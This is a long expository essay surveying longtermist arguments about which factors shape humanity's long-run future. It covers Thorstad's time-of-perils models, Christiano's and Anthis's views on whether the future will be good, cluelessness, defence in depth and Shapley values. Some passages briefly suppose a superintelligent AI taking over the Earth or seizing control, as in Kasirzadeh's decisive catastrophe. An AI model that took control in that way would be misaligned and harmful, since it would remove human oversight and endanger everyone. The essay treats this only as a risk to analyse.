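*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* takes this doubt further by arguing that malevolent and fanatical values might survive even an idealised process of moral reflection. A sadist might still enjoy cruelty after a thousand years of thought, and a fanatic might refuse to take part. This is a serious problem for Ord's long reflection, which would need some way to limit such people's influence without letting whoever runs it exclude anyone they dislike.

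Such people can also be hard to spot. *What is malevolence?* stresses that dark traits come in degrees and are compatible with moral convictions, so a leader's evident sincerity is little reassurance. According to *The Quadra Project*, a column in the local news outlet Cortes Currents, Luke Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* blames leaders with dark traits for the failure of 400 societies over 5,000 years. If that summary is accurate, Kemp goes much further than Althaus and Baumann, who treat personality as one cause among many.

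### What both groups want to change

People who focus on survival and people who focus on suffering agree about many of these factors. Baumann (2020), in *Common ground for longtermists*, argues that nearly all of them should want to prevent great-power war, because it makes extinction, collapse and s-risks more likely. The paper argues that they should also want political systems that keep malevolent people and totalitarian movements out of power, careful reflection before anyone develops dangerous technology, and more concern for future people and for every being that can suffer.

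Compromise is particularly valuable to both groups because technology may let each get most of what it wants. Baumann's example is cultured meat, which would prevent animal suffering without requiring anyone to change their diet.

The overlap may be growing. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes how longtermists have shifted their attention over the past few years towards dangers such as extreme concentration of power, which could decide how everyone lives even if it killed no one. Althaus and Baumann have similar worries. The essay suggests that some of the causes may be sociological, so the shift is only weak evidence that the arguments have become stronger.

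The sharpest disagreement is about measures that only prevent extinction. A well-stocked bunker might let humanity survive a pandemic without making the survivors any kinder or more cooperative. Ord would consider this a clear gain, but it might be a loss to someone who expects the future to contain too much suffering for happiness to make up for. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* argues that preventing extinction could be harmful in expectation, and that its value depends on how humanity would otherwise die out.

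In practice, few measures affect only one kind of risk. Baumann notes that preventing nuclear war might also make politics more stable, which would reduce s-risks. He adds that even someone who cares only about suffering could want humanity to survive if aliens with worse values would otherwise settle the same part of space, though nobody has evidence about what aliens would value.

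## The doubt that we know which factors make the future better

Even someone who expects a good future has reason to doubt that preventing a catastrophe this century is worth much, because another may follow. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high existential risk often makes reducing risk less important if the risk stays high. This challenges many people who put the risk as high as Ord does, since they usually think a high risk makes reducing it more important.

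### If the risk never falls

Suppose every century brings the same risk of extinction, $r$, and every century that humanity survives is worth $v$. Thorstad calls this the Simple Model and credits it to Ord. Let $V$ be the expected value of the future at the start of a century. Humanity survives the century with probability $1-r$, and it then has $v$ and the same prospects as before. So

$$V = (1-r)(v+V), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

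At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and changes nothing afterwards. The chance of surviving the century rises by $fr$, and surviving it is worth $v + V = v/r$. The gain is

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

A 10% cut in risk is therefore worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%. A higher risk makes the cut bigger but makes survival less valuable, and the two effects cancel exactly. If we measure the cut in percentage points instead, the same cut is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one percentage point is worth $0.5v$ when the risk is 2% per century, but only $0.05v$ when it is 20%.

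The time-of-perils hypothesis changes this result completely. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and then falls to a much lower level, $r_l$, for good. Surviving this century is now worth $v/r_l$ instead of $v/r$, so the same cut gains

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r_l} = fv \times \frac{r}{r_l}.$$

The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk during the perilous period is 20% per century. If the risk later falls to 0.1% per century, the cut is worth $20v$, or 200 times as much as when the risk stays at 20%. Each extra century of peril reduces this value by about a fifth, because humanity has to survive that century too.

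| Length of perilous period | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | $2v$ | $20v$ | $200v$ |
| 2 centuries | $1.6v$ | $16v$ | $160v$ |
| 10 centuries | $0.4v$ | $2.8v$ | $26.9v$ |
| 50 centuries | $0.1v$ | $0.1v$ | $0.1v$ |

Thorstad compares the short and long versions to two medical emergencies. A person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life ahead if they survive it, should spend a lot on surviving. A person who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

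A lasting reduction in risk isn't enough by itself, because it also has to be very large. In the Simple Model, cutting the risk by a fraction $f$ in *every* century is worth

$$\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{v}{r}.$$

At $r = 20\%$, a permanent 10% cut in the risk is worth about $0.56v$, and even a permanent 90% cut is worth only $45v$. Permanent peace between the great powers would be roughly a 10% cut, if Ord is right about war's share of the risk. A factor that permanently lowered the risk from 20% to 0.1% would be worth $995v$. On these numbers, finding such a factor, if one exists, is by far the most valuable thing anyone could do.

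The models also assume that this century is as valuable as later ones. If value grows with the square of time, a 10% cut is worth $4.5v$ at a risk of 20% and almost $50{,}000v$ at 0.2%, so growth raises the value of the cut far more when risk is low. If instead every century after this one is worth a million times as much, perhaps because people settle space quickly, the 10% cut is worth $80{,}000v$ even if the risk stays at 20% forever. But if that jump comes only after 50 centuries, the cut is worth about $1.5v$. Thorstad doubts that such growth will begin soon, partly because demographers expect the world's population to shrink.

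### What could make the risk fall and stay low

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), the working paper that preceded *High risk, low reward*, called the time-of-perils hypothesis "probably false". The later draft says more cautiously that the hypothesis isn't well supported. Its main objection is that people who think new technology has made the world dangerous should expect newer technology to make it more dangerous, unless they can explain why the trend will reverse.

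One explanation for why risk would fall is that humanity will become wiser. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity's power had grown faster than its wisdom, and Ord hopes it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity as it matures. Thorstad finds this too vague to support predicting a specific, very large fall in risk. He estimates that uniting the world would make safety at most roughly 20 times as important to its government, because a country with a twentieth of the world's people already bears about a twentieth of the loss from a catastrophe.

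That limit does not account for unity also removing some of the danger, since a united world has no rivals to arm against. But Ord's figure for great-power war suggests this effect is far too small to reduce 20% to 0.1%.

Another explanation is that richer societies will pay for more safety, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model. Thorstad criticised an earlier version, by Aschenbrenner alone, for assuming that consumption drives risk, when most pessimists worry about technology. The newer version lets technology raise the risk directly, which partly answers this criticism. Thorstad adds that safety technology can be dangerous too. A machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, and he reports that some leading pessimists oppose research on such machines for this reason.

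Space settlement is the third candidate he considers. It would protect humanity well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord thinks those make up a tiny share of the risk. Settling Mars would hardly protect people from a superintelligent AI that had taken over the Earth, or from somebody who wanted to kill everyone and could send a pathogen there. The distances between stars might offer real protection, but people won't settle many star systems for a very long time, and a long perilous period makes reducing risk now much less valuable.

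Thorstad sets aside the candidate that many pessimists take most seriously, a superintelligent AI that manages every other risk, saying the question is too complicated for the working paper. In his August 2022 forum post of the same title, he limits his claim to arguments that don't appeal to AI. This is a large gap, because someone who attributes most of their 20% risk estimate to AI usually expects AI to decide what happens afterwards too.

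Matthew Rendall begins his reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, with a figure that economists use, the 0.1% annual chance of extinction assumed in the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change. If that rate never changed, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. Rendall finds the estimate for a century plausible but the one for 10,000 years much too low.

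One of his reasons is that some risks may not exist at all. Nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, but the answer doesn't change from one century to the next. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some technology creates a 20% risk in every century, and a 50% chance that it is harmless. The average risk this century is 10%. Treating that as a constant rate would give humanity a 0.003% chance of surviving 100 centuries. The right answer is about 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the technology is harmless.

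Transition risks don't return once humanity has survived them, but this helps only if new transitions eventually stop. If each century brings another dangerous invention, a series of one-off risks has the same effect as a constant risk.

Rendall suggests a subjective probability of 5% or 10% that something, such as a benign AI or space settlement, will secure humanity's long-term survival. Even a 5% chance greatly raises the value of reducing risk now. If there is a 5% chance that the risk per century falls to 0.1% after this century and a 95% chance that it stays at 20%, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about $1.1v$, or 11 times its value in the Simple Model. If the 5% chance is instead of a fall to one in a million per century, the cut is worth about $1{,}000v$.

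A commenter asked him why he chose 5% and not 0.5% or 50%. He replied that it was just his judgement, and that 0.5% seemed too low. Thorstad could fairly say that this isn't much of an argument. But to conclude that reducing risk has only modest value, you need to be extremely confident that lasting safety will never come. Thorstad's doubts about wisdom, wealth and space don't justify that confidence, especially since he leaves out AI.

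Both men agree that reducing particular risks one at a time won't solve the problem. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, suspects that humanity needs something that changes the whole situation.

### Christiano's argument for optimism

So far we have assumed that $v$ is positive. If the future would be bad, everything in the table changes sign, and surviving a time of perils to reach lasting safety would be a disaster because the bad future would last.

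In 2013 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason for optimism in *Why might the future be good?* He thinks that if people could choose their successors' values, natural selection would favour patience, rather than selfishness as many people expect. Patient investors end up with more money, and people who care about the government in a hundred years will use their influence to shape it instead of winning today's fights. In a thousand years, the most influential values would be those of people who cared today about what happens then.

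The critique *Should we expect the future to be good*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. People who care most about the long-term future will have more influence over it than others.
2. Their values are only modestly worse than Christiano's own, as judged by Christiano.
3. If people like this have the most influence, the future will be good.

The first premise is less secure than it looks. The critique points out that people who care about the far future may hesitate to do anything drastic, because they know how badly it could turn out and are unsure of their own values. Someone with short-term goals worries less about this but can still change the long run by accident. The critique's example is Donald Trump's withdrawal of the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

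Christiano also assumes that people will learn to pass on their values accurately. Today, parents make very imperfect copies of themselves, and a foundation gradually takes on the values of the people it hires. He conceded to a commenter that values might change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, and that he hadn't addressed this. He thought humanity would probably manage that transition, with confidence above 50% but well short of 90%.

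To support the second premise, Christiano notes that people tend to give generous answers when they think about the far future, and that most approve of further reflection. He guesses that a mixture of humanity's long-term values would be perhaps ten times worse than his own, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admits that he mostly has academics and intellectuals in mind.

Fanatics are the obvious problem, since they can be very patient. The critique uses a standard equation from evolutionary game theory,

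$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i(f_i - \bar f),$$

where $x_i$ is group $i$'s share of the population, $f_i$ is the rate at which its values spread, and $\bar f$ is the average rate. A group grows as a share of the population when its values spread faster than average.

Suppose people with roughly Christiano's values start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, one fanatical group starts at 0.2% and spreads at 1.8, and the impatient majority makes up the rest and spreads at 1. Christiano's group first grows at the majority's expense, to a peak of about 20%. It then shrinks because the fanatics have pulled the average rate above 1.5, and eventually nearly everyone is a fanatic.

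Nobody knows the real rates, and they surely change. Fanatical movements, for example, have often grown quickly in times of fear and then collapsed. Still, the model shows that selection for patience can't produce good values unless patient people already have them. Christiano says that selection among good long-term planners shouldn't favor some values over others, so nearly all his optimism has to come from the second premise.

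The third premise can fail even if the right people win. They might build an AI that doesn't share their values, or give it values they would later regret. According to the critique, the future depends on too many interacting unknowns for anyone to say precisely how likely it is to go well.

Christiano thinks altruists would produce most of the value in the future even with 1% of the resources, because selfish people have little reason to create large, happy populations. *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* relies less on altruists and starts from the premise that people are lazy, not evil. Farms make animals suffer because this produces food cheaply, and more advanced technology should allow cheaper methods that involve no suffering. People will also make small efforts to prevent suffering, and the effort required should shrink.

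This is a plausible account of factory farming but a poor one of cruelty that people want for its own sake. It also shows only that suffering would fall, and even an empty universe would have no suffering. To conclude that the future will be good, we also need a reason to expect a lot of happiness.

### Anthis's case against confidence

In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Jacy Anthis (2022) lists arguments for and against the view that human expansion into space would be good, and scores their weight. He complains that most longtermists he has talked to had never considered the question, although their focus on preventing extinction depends on it.

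His reasons for hope include historical progress, the human tendency to want good things more than bad ones, and the benefits of cooperation. He weighs these against humanity's record of harming people and animals, the use of suffering as a threat, and the possibility that most future minds will be small, strange and powerless. Cooperation may do little for minds that have nothing to offer in return. He also suspects that good outcomes are more complicated than bad ones and so harder to produce.

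When Anthis combined the scores in different ways, the total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages show how often different methods of adding up subjective scores gave each result, not how likely the future is to be good or bad. The arguments overlap, so it's easy to count the same evidence twice, and Anthis warns readers not to take such estimates too seriously. Changing the method can change the answer from good to bad, which supports his claim that nobody should be confident but gives little support to any particular number.

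A common response is that humanity should survive anyway and decide later whether to continue, because extinction is irreversible. Anthis thinks this argument is circular when the worry is that future people will choose badly. A civilisation that had spread across the stars would also be hard to end.

How much the option is worth depends on how likely people are to use it. Suppose a surviving civilisation has an equal chance of being worth $+1$ or $-3$, and in the bad case it would end itself or reform to a value of zero with probability $q$. The expected value of survival is

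$$0.5 - 1.5(1-q),$$

which is positive only if $q$ is above two-thirds. A cruel government that had lasted a million years would be very unlikely to meet that standard. If the bad future were only as bad as the good one was good, however, any chance of reform at all would make survival worthwhile.

Anthis concludes that longtermists should move some resources from preventing extinction to improving the quality of the future, for instance by extending moral concern to more kinds of beings.

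### The worlds that need saving

The average future may also be the wrong one to consider. In *Which World Gets Saved*, Trammell points out that an effort to prevent a catastrophe makes a difference only in worlds where that catastrophe would otherwise have happened, and those worlds may be unusual. MacAskill used this argument to place less value on preventing extinction, but in some cases it can imply that prevention would do more harm than good.

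Trammell imagines two hypotheses about human psychology: either people will eventually become peaceful, or some rage will always remain and keep producing wars and mass torture. To add some numbers, suppose there is a 70% chance that the peaceful hypothesis is true, and that the future is worth $+10$ if it is and $-10$ if the violent one is. An asteroid is equally likely to strike in either case, so deflecting it saves a future worth $+4$ on average.

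Now suppose a world war would end humanity with a probability of 1% if people are peaceful by nature and 10% if they are violent. Given that such a war was coming, the chance that people are peaceful is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.01}{0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.1} \approx 19\%.$$

Preventing the war therefore saves a future worth about $-6.2$ on average. In this example, preventing the war would do harm and deflecting an asteroid would do good, although both prevent extinction in a world that is good on average.

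Few people should accept that conclusion about real wars. As a commenter on *Which World Gets Saved* objected, many catastrophes would be accidents, and an accidental nuclear war would be little evidence of how violent people are. If the two hypotheses made war equally likely, preventing it would be worth $+4$, just like deflecting the asteroid. Another commenter pointed out that behaviour depends heavily on circumstances, so one leader's decision to start a war is weak evidence about humanity's permanent character. Other people's efforts to stop the war are evidence in humanity's favour.

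The argument gives some guidance about factors. A programme that prevents war by making people kinder would also improve the world it saves, while a missile defence that works just as well for a brutal population would not have this added benefit. Trammell made this point about efforts to extend moral concern to more beings, which would reduce war only if they first changed people's values.

### Judgement calls and cluelessness

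Each of these arguments adds another unknown. Someone who wants to know whether reducing extinction risk is good may also have to consider what aliens would do with the space humanity leaves empty, and arguments nobody has thought of yet. These considerations point in different directions for different reasons, and there is no obvious way to weigh them, so they can't be ignored as they could be if they were perfectly balanced.

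Philosophers call someone clueless about an action if they have no good grounds for thinking that its overall consequences would be better or worse than those of the alternative. The philosopher Hilary Greaves and others had raised similar doubts about other good causes. Buhler (2025), in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, argues that these doubts also apply to preventing extinction, which many longtermists had thought was an exception. Two experts could know every argument on the subject and still disagree, because at some point each has to rely on an intuition they can't defend with further argument.

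Buhler then suggests that these intuitions may come from evolution, which may have favoured people who were hopeful about humanity's future and wanted more descendants. If so, people might believe that a bigger future is better whether or not it's true. He leaves open how strong this explanation is, and he doesn't conclude that extinction would be good. A belief can have a suspicious origin without the opposite belief being correct.

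That explanation is the weakest part of the essay. In the discussion below it, Cody Fenwick replied that an evolutionary story is easy to invent for almost any belief. Buhler would need evidence that this kind of optimism is heritable and that selection favoured it. Many people also feel nothing is especially good about creating additional happy lives, and it would be strange for that intuition to be so common if evolution had pushed everyone towards the opposite one.

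But the problem of weighing the arguments doesn't depend on evolution, and the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell answered it more directly. He thinks all reasoning needs judgement calls. Nobody can prove that the universe didn't appear five minutes ago, complete with false memories, but people still shouldn't suspend judgement about it. He thinks it is similarly clear that everyone dying would be bad. People can be very unsure how the future will go and still be confident that humanity's survival is good *in expectation*.

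Anthony DiGiovanni, who has worked on this question at length, replied that a judgement about how human survival affects all the welfare in the cosmos is an extraordinary claim, so it needs better support than an ordinary belief about the past. He thinks people should use imprecise probabilities when their evidence doesn't justify exact ones.

An imprecise probability differs from an ordinary 50% guess. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a surviving civilisation would be worth either $+1$ or $-1$, and $p$ is the probability that it is worth $+1$. The expected value of survival is then $2p-1$. A 50% guess makes this 0, while evidence that supports any value of $p$ from 0.4 to 0.7 gives a range from $-0.2$ to $+0.4$. On a common rule for such cases, one option is better than another only if its expected value is higher across the whole range, so here neither survival nor extinction is better than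 the other.

If survival brings a small extra benefit of 0.05, someone with a precise probability of exactly 50%, who was indifferent before, should now prefer survival. For the person with the imprecise probability, the range only moves to between $-0.15$ and $+0.45$, so they still have no verdict.

Two essays from June 2025 that cite *Which World Gets Saved* take this doubt further. Their titles state their conclusions: *Why intuitive comparisons of large-scale impact are unjustified* and *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. Unawareness means that people haven't thought of some of the possibilities, so they can't assign probabilities of any kind to them. An essay from January of that year, *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues against the view that a rational person always has exact probabilities.

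Chappell objects that suspending judgement isn't automatically the careful choice, because it prevents good judgements as well as bad ones. He thinks a method that leaves people neutral about whether everyone dies is obviously unfit for important decisions, and that this is a reason to reject such wide ranges of probability. DiGiovanni answers that an intuition about what to do isn't evidence about the far future, and that it is arbitrary to be more precise than the evidence allows.

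Neither of them can settle this without assuming part of what the other denies. But people can argue about how wide the range should be. If $p$ ran from 0.55 to 0.9, survival would come out ahead at every value, so imprecision would not change the verdict. Christiano's and Anthis's arguments therefore still matter to someone who accepts imprecise probabilities, if those arguments can move the bottom of the range above the break-even point. Work that raises the value of surviving futures can do the same.

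Chappell's example also combines two questions, as another commenter on Buhler's essay noticed. The first is how bad everyone's death would be for the people who died, and it would be terrible for them whatever doubts we have about the far future. The second is whether it's bad that nobody lives afterwards, and longtermists usually rely on the answer to this question.

Thorstad similarly allows that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today alone. Reducing the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point would save about 80 million of them in expectation. For a strict impartialist, even this may be like the extra 0.05, a definite benefit that is too small to determine whether the effort is worthwhile overall when trillions of future lives could be good or bad. Someone who gives more weight to people alive now, or who sets aside consequences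 that nobody can assess, has enough reason to act.

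## How factors are identified and how they combine

People consider war, technology, tyranny and cruel leaders possible factors in humanity's long-run future mostly because someone suspected they mattered and then argued for it. A more systematic search might find factors that nobody had suspected, and researchers have proposed several ways to do one.

### Where people could stop a disaster

Most harmful events do not come close to killing everyone. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) attributes this to three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or leaving survivors who never recover.

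Let $c$ be the probability that a danger gets past prevention, $g$ the probability that it then gets past response, and $e$ the probability that it then gets past resilience. The probability that this danger causes extinction is

$$p = c\,g\,e.$$

Suppose $c$ is 20%, $g$ is 50% and $e$ is 10%, so that $p$ is 1%. Cutting $g$ by ten percentage points lowers $p$ to 0.8%, while cutting $e$ by only five points lowers $p$ to 0.5%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking how many times people could halve each probability, because halving any of the three halves the risk.

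Some layers hardly work against some dangers. A large asteroid impact does global damage almost at once, so money for a response would do much less than money for detecting asteroids or securing food supplies. If all three layers have a decent chance of working, it's usually best to spread a large budget across them. Suppose the first halving of the risk in any layer costs $1 billion, the second $2 billion and the third $4 billion. Spending $7 billion on one layer buys three halvings and cuts the risk to an eighth, while spreading it across all three buys five and cuts the risk to a thirty-second.

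This way of thinking also separates dangers that look alike. For example, a false alarm might start a nuclear war that causes a nuclear winter, or a conventional war might turn nuclear and cause civilisation to collapse, after which a later disaster might kill the survivors. Better warning systems and food reserves would help most in the first case, while diplomacy and plans for rebuilding would help most in the second.

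On this approach, a risk factor is anything that weakens the layers of defence against many dangers at once. A regional war that makes countries less willing to cooperate is an example. If poor cooperation made $c$, $g$ and $e$ each a fifth larger, the risk would rise by 73%, because $1.2^3 \approx 1.73$. Someone who looked at only one layer would see a rise of only 20%.

One disaster can also disable the defences against another. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack elsewhere had diverted flights to that airport, and the congestion prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Similarly, two global catastrophes in quick succession might kill everyone even if neither would have done so alone. *Extinction of the human species* makes the more hopeful point that a civilisation which handles lesser catastrophes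 well will have more resources and better institutions when a worse one comes.

The same condition may strengthen one defence and weaken another. Travel restrictions slow a pandemic but may slow research on a treatment. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places could best withstand global catastrophes, finds that none is resilient against all of them. Isolation and self-sufficiency help in many scenarios, but even Australia, which does well in the widest range, would need trade and international cooperation.

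The method covers only extinction. It would need different layers to cover permanent dystopia, because a refuge stocked with food and seeds would not help remove a dictator.

### The distance to lasting outcomes

Shovelain and Kristoffersson, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, start from the world's present position instead of separate disasters. In their state-space model, each possible state of the world is a point whose coordinates measure its distance from permanent outcomes. In their example, one axis measures the distance to an AI that secures humanity's future, and the other measures the distance to an AI that causes an existential catastrophe. When either distance reaches zero, the world enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave.

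People can find exactly where they disagree by drawing the path they expect the world to take. Two researchers may expect a safety programme to have the same effect, but one may think dangerous AI is much closer. If it is, the programme may not have time to change the path before a catastrophe happens.

A commenter on the model added that whether a research project helps depends on how far away both outcomes are. Suppose that the good outcome is 100 units away and the bad one 10, and that ordinary research covers 10 units a year towards the good outcome and one towards the bad. Both would arrive in ten years. A project that adds five units towards the good outcome and one towards the bad would bring the good outcome forward to 9.5 years and the bad one to nine. The project would therefore lead to catastrophe, even though it adds more units towards the good outcome.

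The model can also represent uncertainty, by giving the probability of each move from one state to another. Here is a small example with invented numbers. In each decade, a world where the great powers get on well has a 10% chance of reaching lasting safety, a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of becoming tense. A tense world has a 2% chance of safety, a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of calming down. Let $s_c$ and $s_t$ be the chances of eventually reaching safety from a calm and a tense world. Then

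$$s_c = 0.10 + 0.69s_c + 0.20s_t, \qquad s_t = 0.02 + 0.20s_c + 0.73s_t,$$

which gives about 71% for the calm world and 60% for the tense one. Calming a tense world therefore adds 11 points. If a calm world could never become tense again, its chance of safety would be 91%, which is another 20 points. In this example, keeping the peace matters more than making it, and a comparison of the two worlds at a single date would miss this.

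The hard part is defining "distance". Shovelain and Kristoffersson suggest working hours, computing time, calendar time and probability, among other measures, but leave the choice open. These measures can give very different results. If progress depends on a few sudden insights, an outcome might be thousands of working hours away, or one good idea away. Shovelain and Kristoffersson accept that the model won't be very useful unless somebody calibrates it, so for now it is better for finding disagreements than for settling them.

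### Arrows from conditions to risks

Researchers draw causal diagrams with an arrow from each condition to whatever it affects, then follow the arrows to see which risks a condition could raise. This method doesn't require a measure of distance.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* uses such a diagram to trace how existing kinds of AI might raise six types of existential risk. One path runs through social media, where recommendation systems can spread false claims about vaccines and make the public less cooperative in a pandemic. Another runs through cybersecurity, which contributes to catastrophes in the diagram only through its effect on relations between countries, for example when attacks become easier than defence.

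Tension between countries affects five of the six sources of risk, through arms races and the use of nuclear or biological weapons. The way AI changes relations between governments and their citizens affects only one, a stable repressive regime. The paper treats this difference as a tentative reason to study relations between countries first, but describes any such ranking as speculative.

Counting arrows is a poor way to measure importance. On Ord's figures, a condition that doubled the risks from climate change and natural pandemics would add about 0.11 percentage points, while one that raised the risk from AI by a tenth would add a whole point with half as many arrows. The count also depends on how the author divides up the risks. Splitting biological risk into natural and engineered pandemics, for example, would add an arrow to every condition that worsens epidemics. There is no standard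 way to divide the risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that the choice and grouping of such risks in broad overviews seems fairly subjective.

The 2022 diagram deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits, so it can't show whether AI raises or lowers existential risk overall. That would require adding arrows for the ways AI could reduce risk and estimating the strength of each one. Clare did something similar for war, and his model was then criticized for having no feedback loops.

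### Benevolence, intelligence and power

Shovelain also helped to write a framework about people and organisations. MichaelA and JustinShovelain (2020), in *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power*, describe them by three traits:

- **Benevolence:** how well their values fit the goal of improving the long-term future.
- **Intelligence:** the knowledge and mental abilities that help them make and carry out plans.
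- **Power:** other resources that help them carry out plans, such as money, political influence or physical force.

The central claim is that making people more capable helps only if they are benevolent enough. For example, information about new technologies may be useful when given to a policymaker who cares about all countries and generations, but harmful when given to a more nationalistic one.

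A simple formula reproduces most of the framework. Let $b$ be benevolence, which is negative for someone who wants to do harm. Let $i$ be intelligence, $w$ power, and $k$ the harm that a powerful person does by mistake. Their effect on the future is then

$$V = w(bi - k).$$

More benevolence never makes $V$ worse. More intelligence improves $V$ only if $b$ is above zero. More power improves it only if $bi$ is greater than $k$, which requires enough benevolence and intelligence.

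If $k = 0.2$, a well-meaning but badly informed minister with $b = 0.5$, $i = 0.2$ and $w = 1$ has an effect of $-0.1$, and doubling their power doubles the harm. Raising $i$ to 0.6 instead changes the effect to $+0.1$. For a malicious minister with $b = -0.5$, however, the same increase in $i$ would change the effect from $-0.3$ to $-0.5$.

Economic growth gives humanity as a whole more power, so the argument about growth is partly about whether humanity is above the threshold. Nobody knows where the threshold is, and it varies with the kind of help. MichaelA and JustinShovelain suggest that a purely selfish government might be safe to teach about global priorities but not about biotechnology.

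Marisa Jurczyk, a commenter, suspected that benevolence might be the hardest of the three traits to increase. If so, the safest trait to improve may also offer the least progress for a given effort. MichaelA replied that it can also be hard to increase intelligence or power *safely*, because the help has to reach the right people and stay with them. He added that each trait has many parts, some much easier to change than others. For example, teaching someone a few facts about existential risk is probably easier than making them a better critical thinker.

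Another commenter, EdoArad, objected that the traits overlap. Economic growth may have made people less violent, in which case more power led to more benevolence. Incentives are also hard to classify, since a scientist may produce useful knowledge for pay without caring about future generations. MichaelA put incentives under benevolence but admitted that they didn't fit very neatly. The overlap matters because the formula changes one trait while holding the others fixed. If growth also makes people more benevolent, it could be good even for a society that starts below the threshold. Growth could also be bad for a society that starts above the threshold if power corrupts people.

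Carl Shulman suggested paying more attention to tools that mainly help people with good aims or true beliefs. The rules of reproducible science give prestige to researchers with real results and make it harder to use that prestige to promote a false claim. Democracy similarly gives power to people who can win elections, but limits what they can do with it. This seems better than choosing whom to empower, because nobody has to measure anyone's benevolence. Anyone who tried would be tempted to give high scores to people who shared their idea of a good future.

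### Why separate contributions don't add up

After identifying factors by any method, people still have to work out their combined effect. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance if neither of two factors is present, 2% if one is and 10% if both are. Both are present now. Removing either would lower the chance by 8 percentage points, but removing both would lower it by only 9. Adding up the factors' contributions on Ord's measure would give 16 points, because it would count 7 points twice.

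The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this double counting. It is a factor's average contribution over every order in which people could remove the factors. Here, a factor saves 8 points if it goes first and 1 point if it goes last, so its value is

$$\frac{(10-2)+(2-1)}{2} = 4.5,$$

and the two values add up to 9, as they should. The table compares this case with two others.

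| How the factors combine | Risk with neither, one, both | Saved by removing one | Saved by removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly dangerous together | 1%, 2%, 10% | 8 points | 9 points | 4.5 points |
| Independent effects | 1%, 5.5%, 10% | 4.5 points | 9 points | 4.5 points |
| Either is nearly enough | 1%, 9%, 10% | 1 point | 9 points | 4.5 points |

The Shapley value is a fair way to divide blame for the present risk, but a poor guide to policy, because it is the same in all three cases while the best policy differs. When the factors are dangerous mostly in combination, removing either one eliminates almost all of the risk, which is why Baumann thinks that one healthy condition may be enough. When either factor alone is nearly enough to cause the catastrophe, removing one reduces the risk very little unless somebody also removes the other.

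That choice depends on what other people are doing. If someone else will remove the other factor with probability $q$, removing this one saves an expected $8 - 7q$ points in the top row and $1 + 7q$ in the bottom row. Someone else's success on one factor can therefore reduce the value of removing the other from 8 points to 1, as in the top row, or raise it from 1 to 8, as in the bottom row.

A model with two yes-or-no factors needs four probabilities, one for each combination. A model with ten needs 1,024, and nobody could estimate that many with any confidence. Most models therefore leave out the interactions between factors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, for example, say that their calculation doesn't consider how different layers of defence or different risks affect each other.

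### How small harms build up

Interactions matter most when many harms are each too small to look dangerous. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence taking control. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

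In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, no single AI system has threatened humanity's survival, but AI has filled public debate with convincing fakes and eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Surveillance has made people distrust their governments. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people no longer know what information to believe. Governments are too busy with problems at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

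A decisive catastrophe has one source and reaches almost every part of society at once. An accumulative catastrophe has many sources. They first damage particular areas, such as the job market or the news, and the danger grows as problems in one area cause problems in others.

Several harms together can raise risk by much more than the sum of their separate effects. In a simple model, a society faces one large shock each decade and collapses if the shock exceeds its resilience $R$, which happens with probability $e^{-R}$. At $R = 7$, the risk is 0.09% a decade. If each of five harms lowers $R$ by 1, any one alone adds about 0.16 percentage points, so adding up their separate effects gives an expected increase of 0.8 points. Together, they lower $R$ to 2 and raise the risk to 13.5%, an increase of more than 13 points. Repairing any one of the five would then reduce the risk to 5%. The size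 of the effect depends on the formula, and would be smaller if enormous shocks were more common, as they are for wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's civilisation is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted the whole world. The example supports the claim that harm can spread everywhere, but an existential catastrophe also has to be permanent, and the world economy soon recovered from Covid. The 2040 story gives little reason why the survivors could never rebuild, which is the weakest step in the argument.

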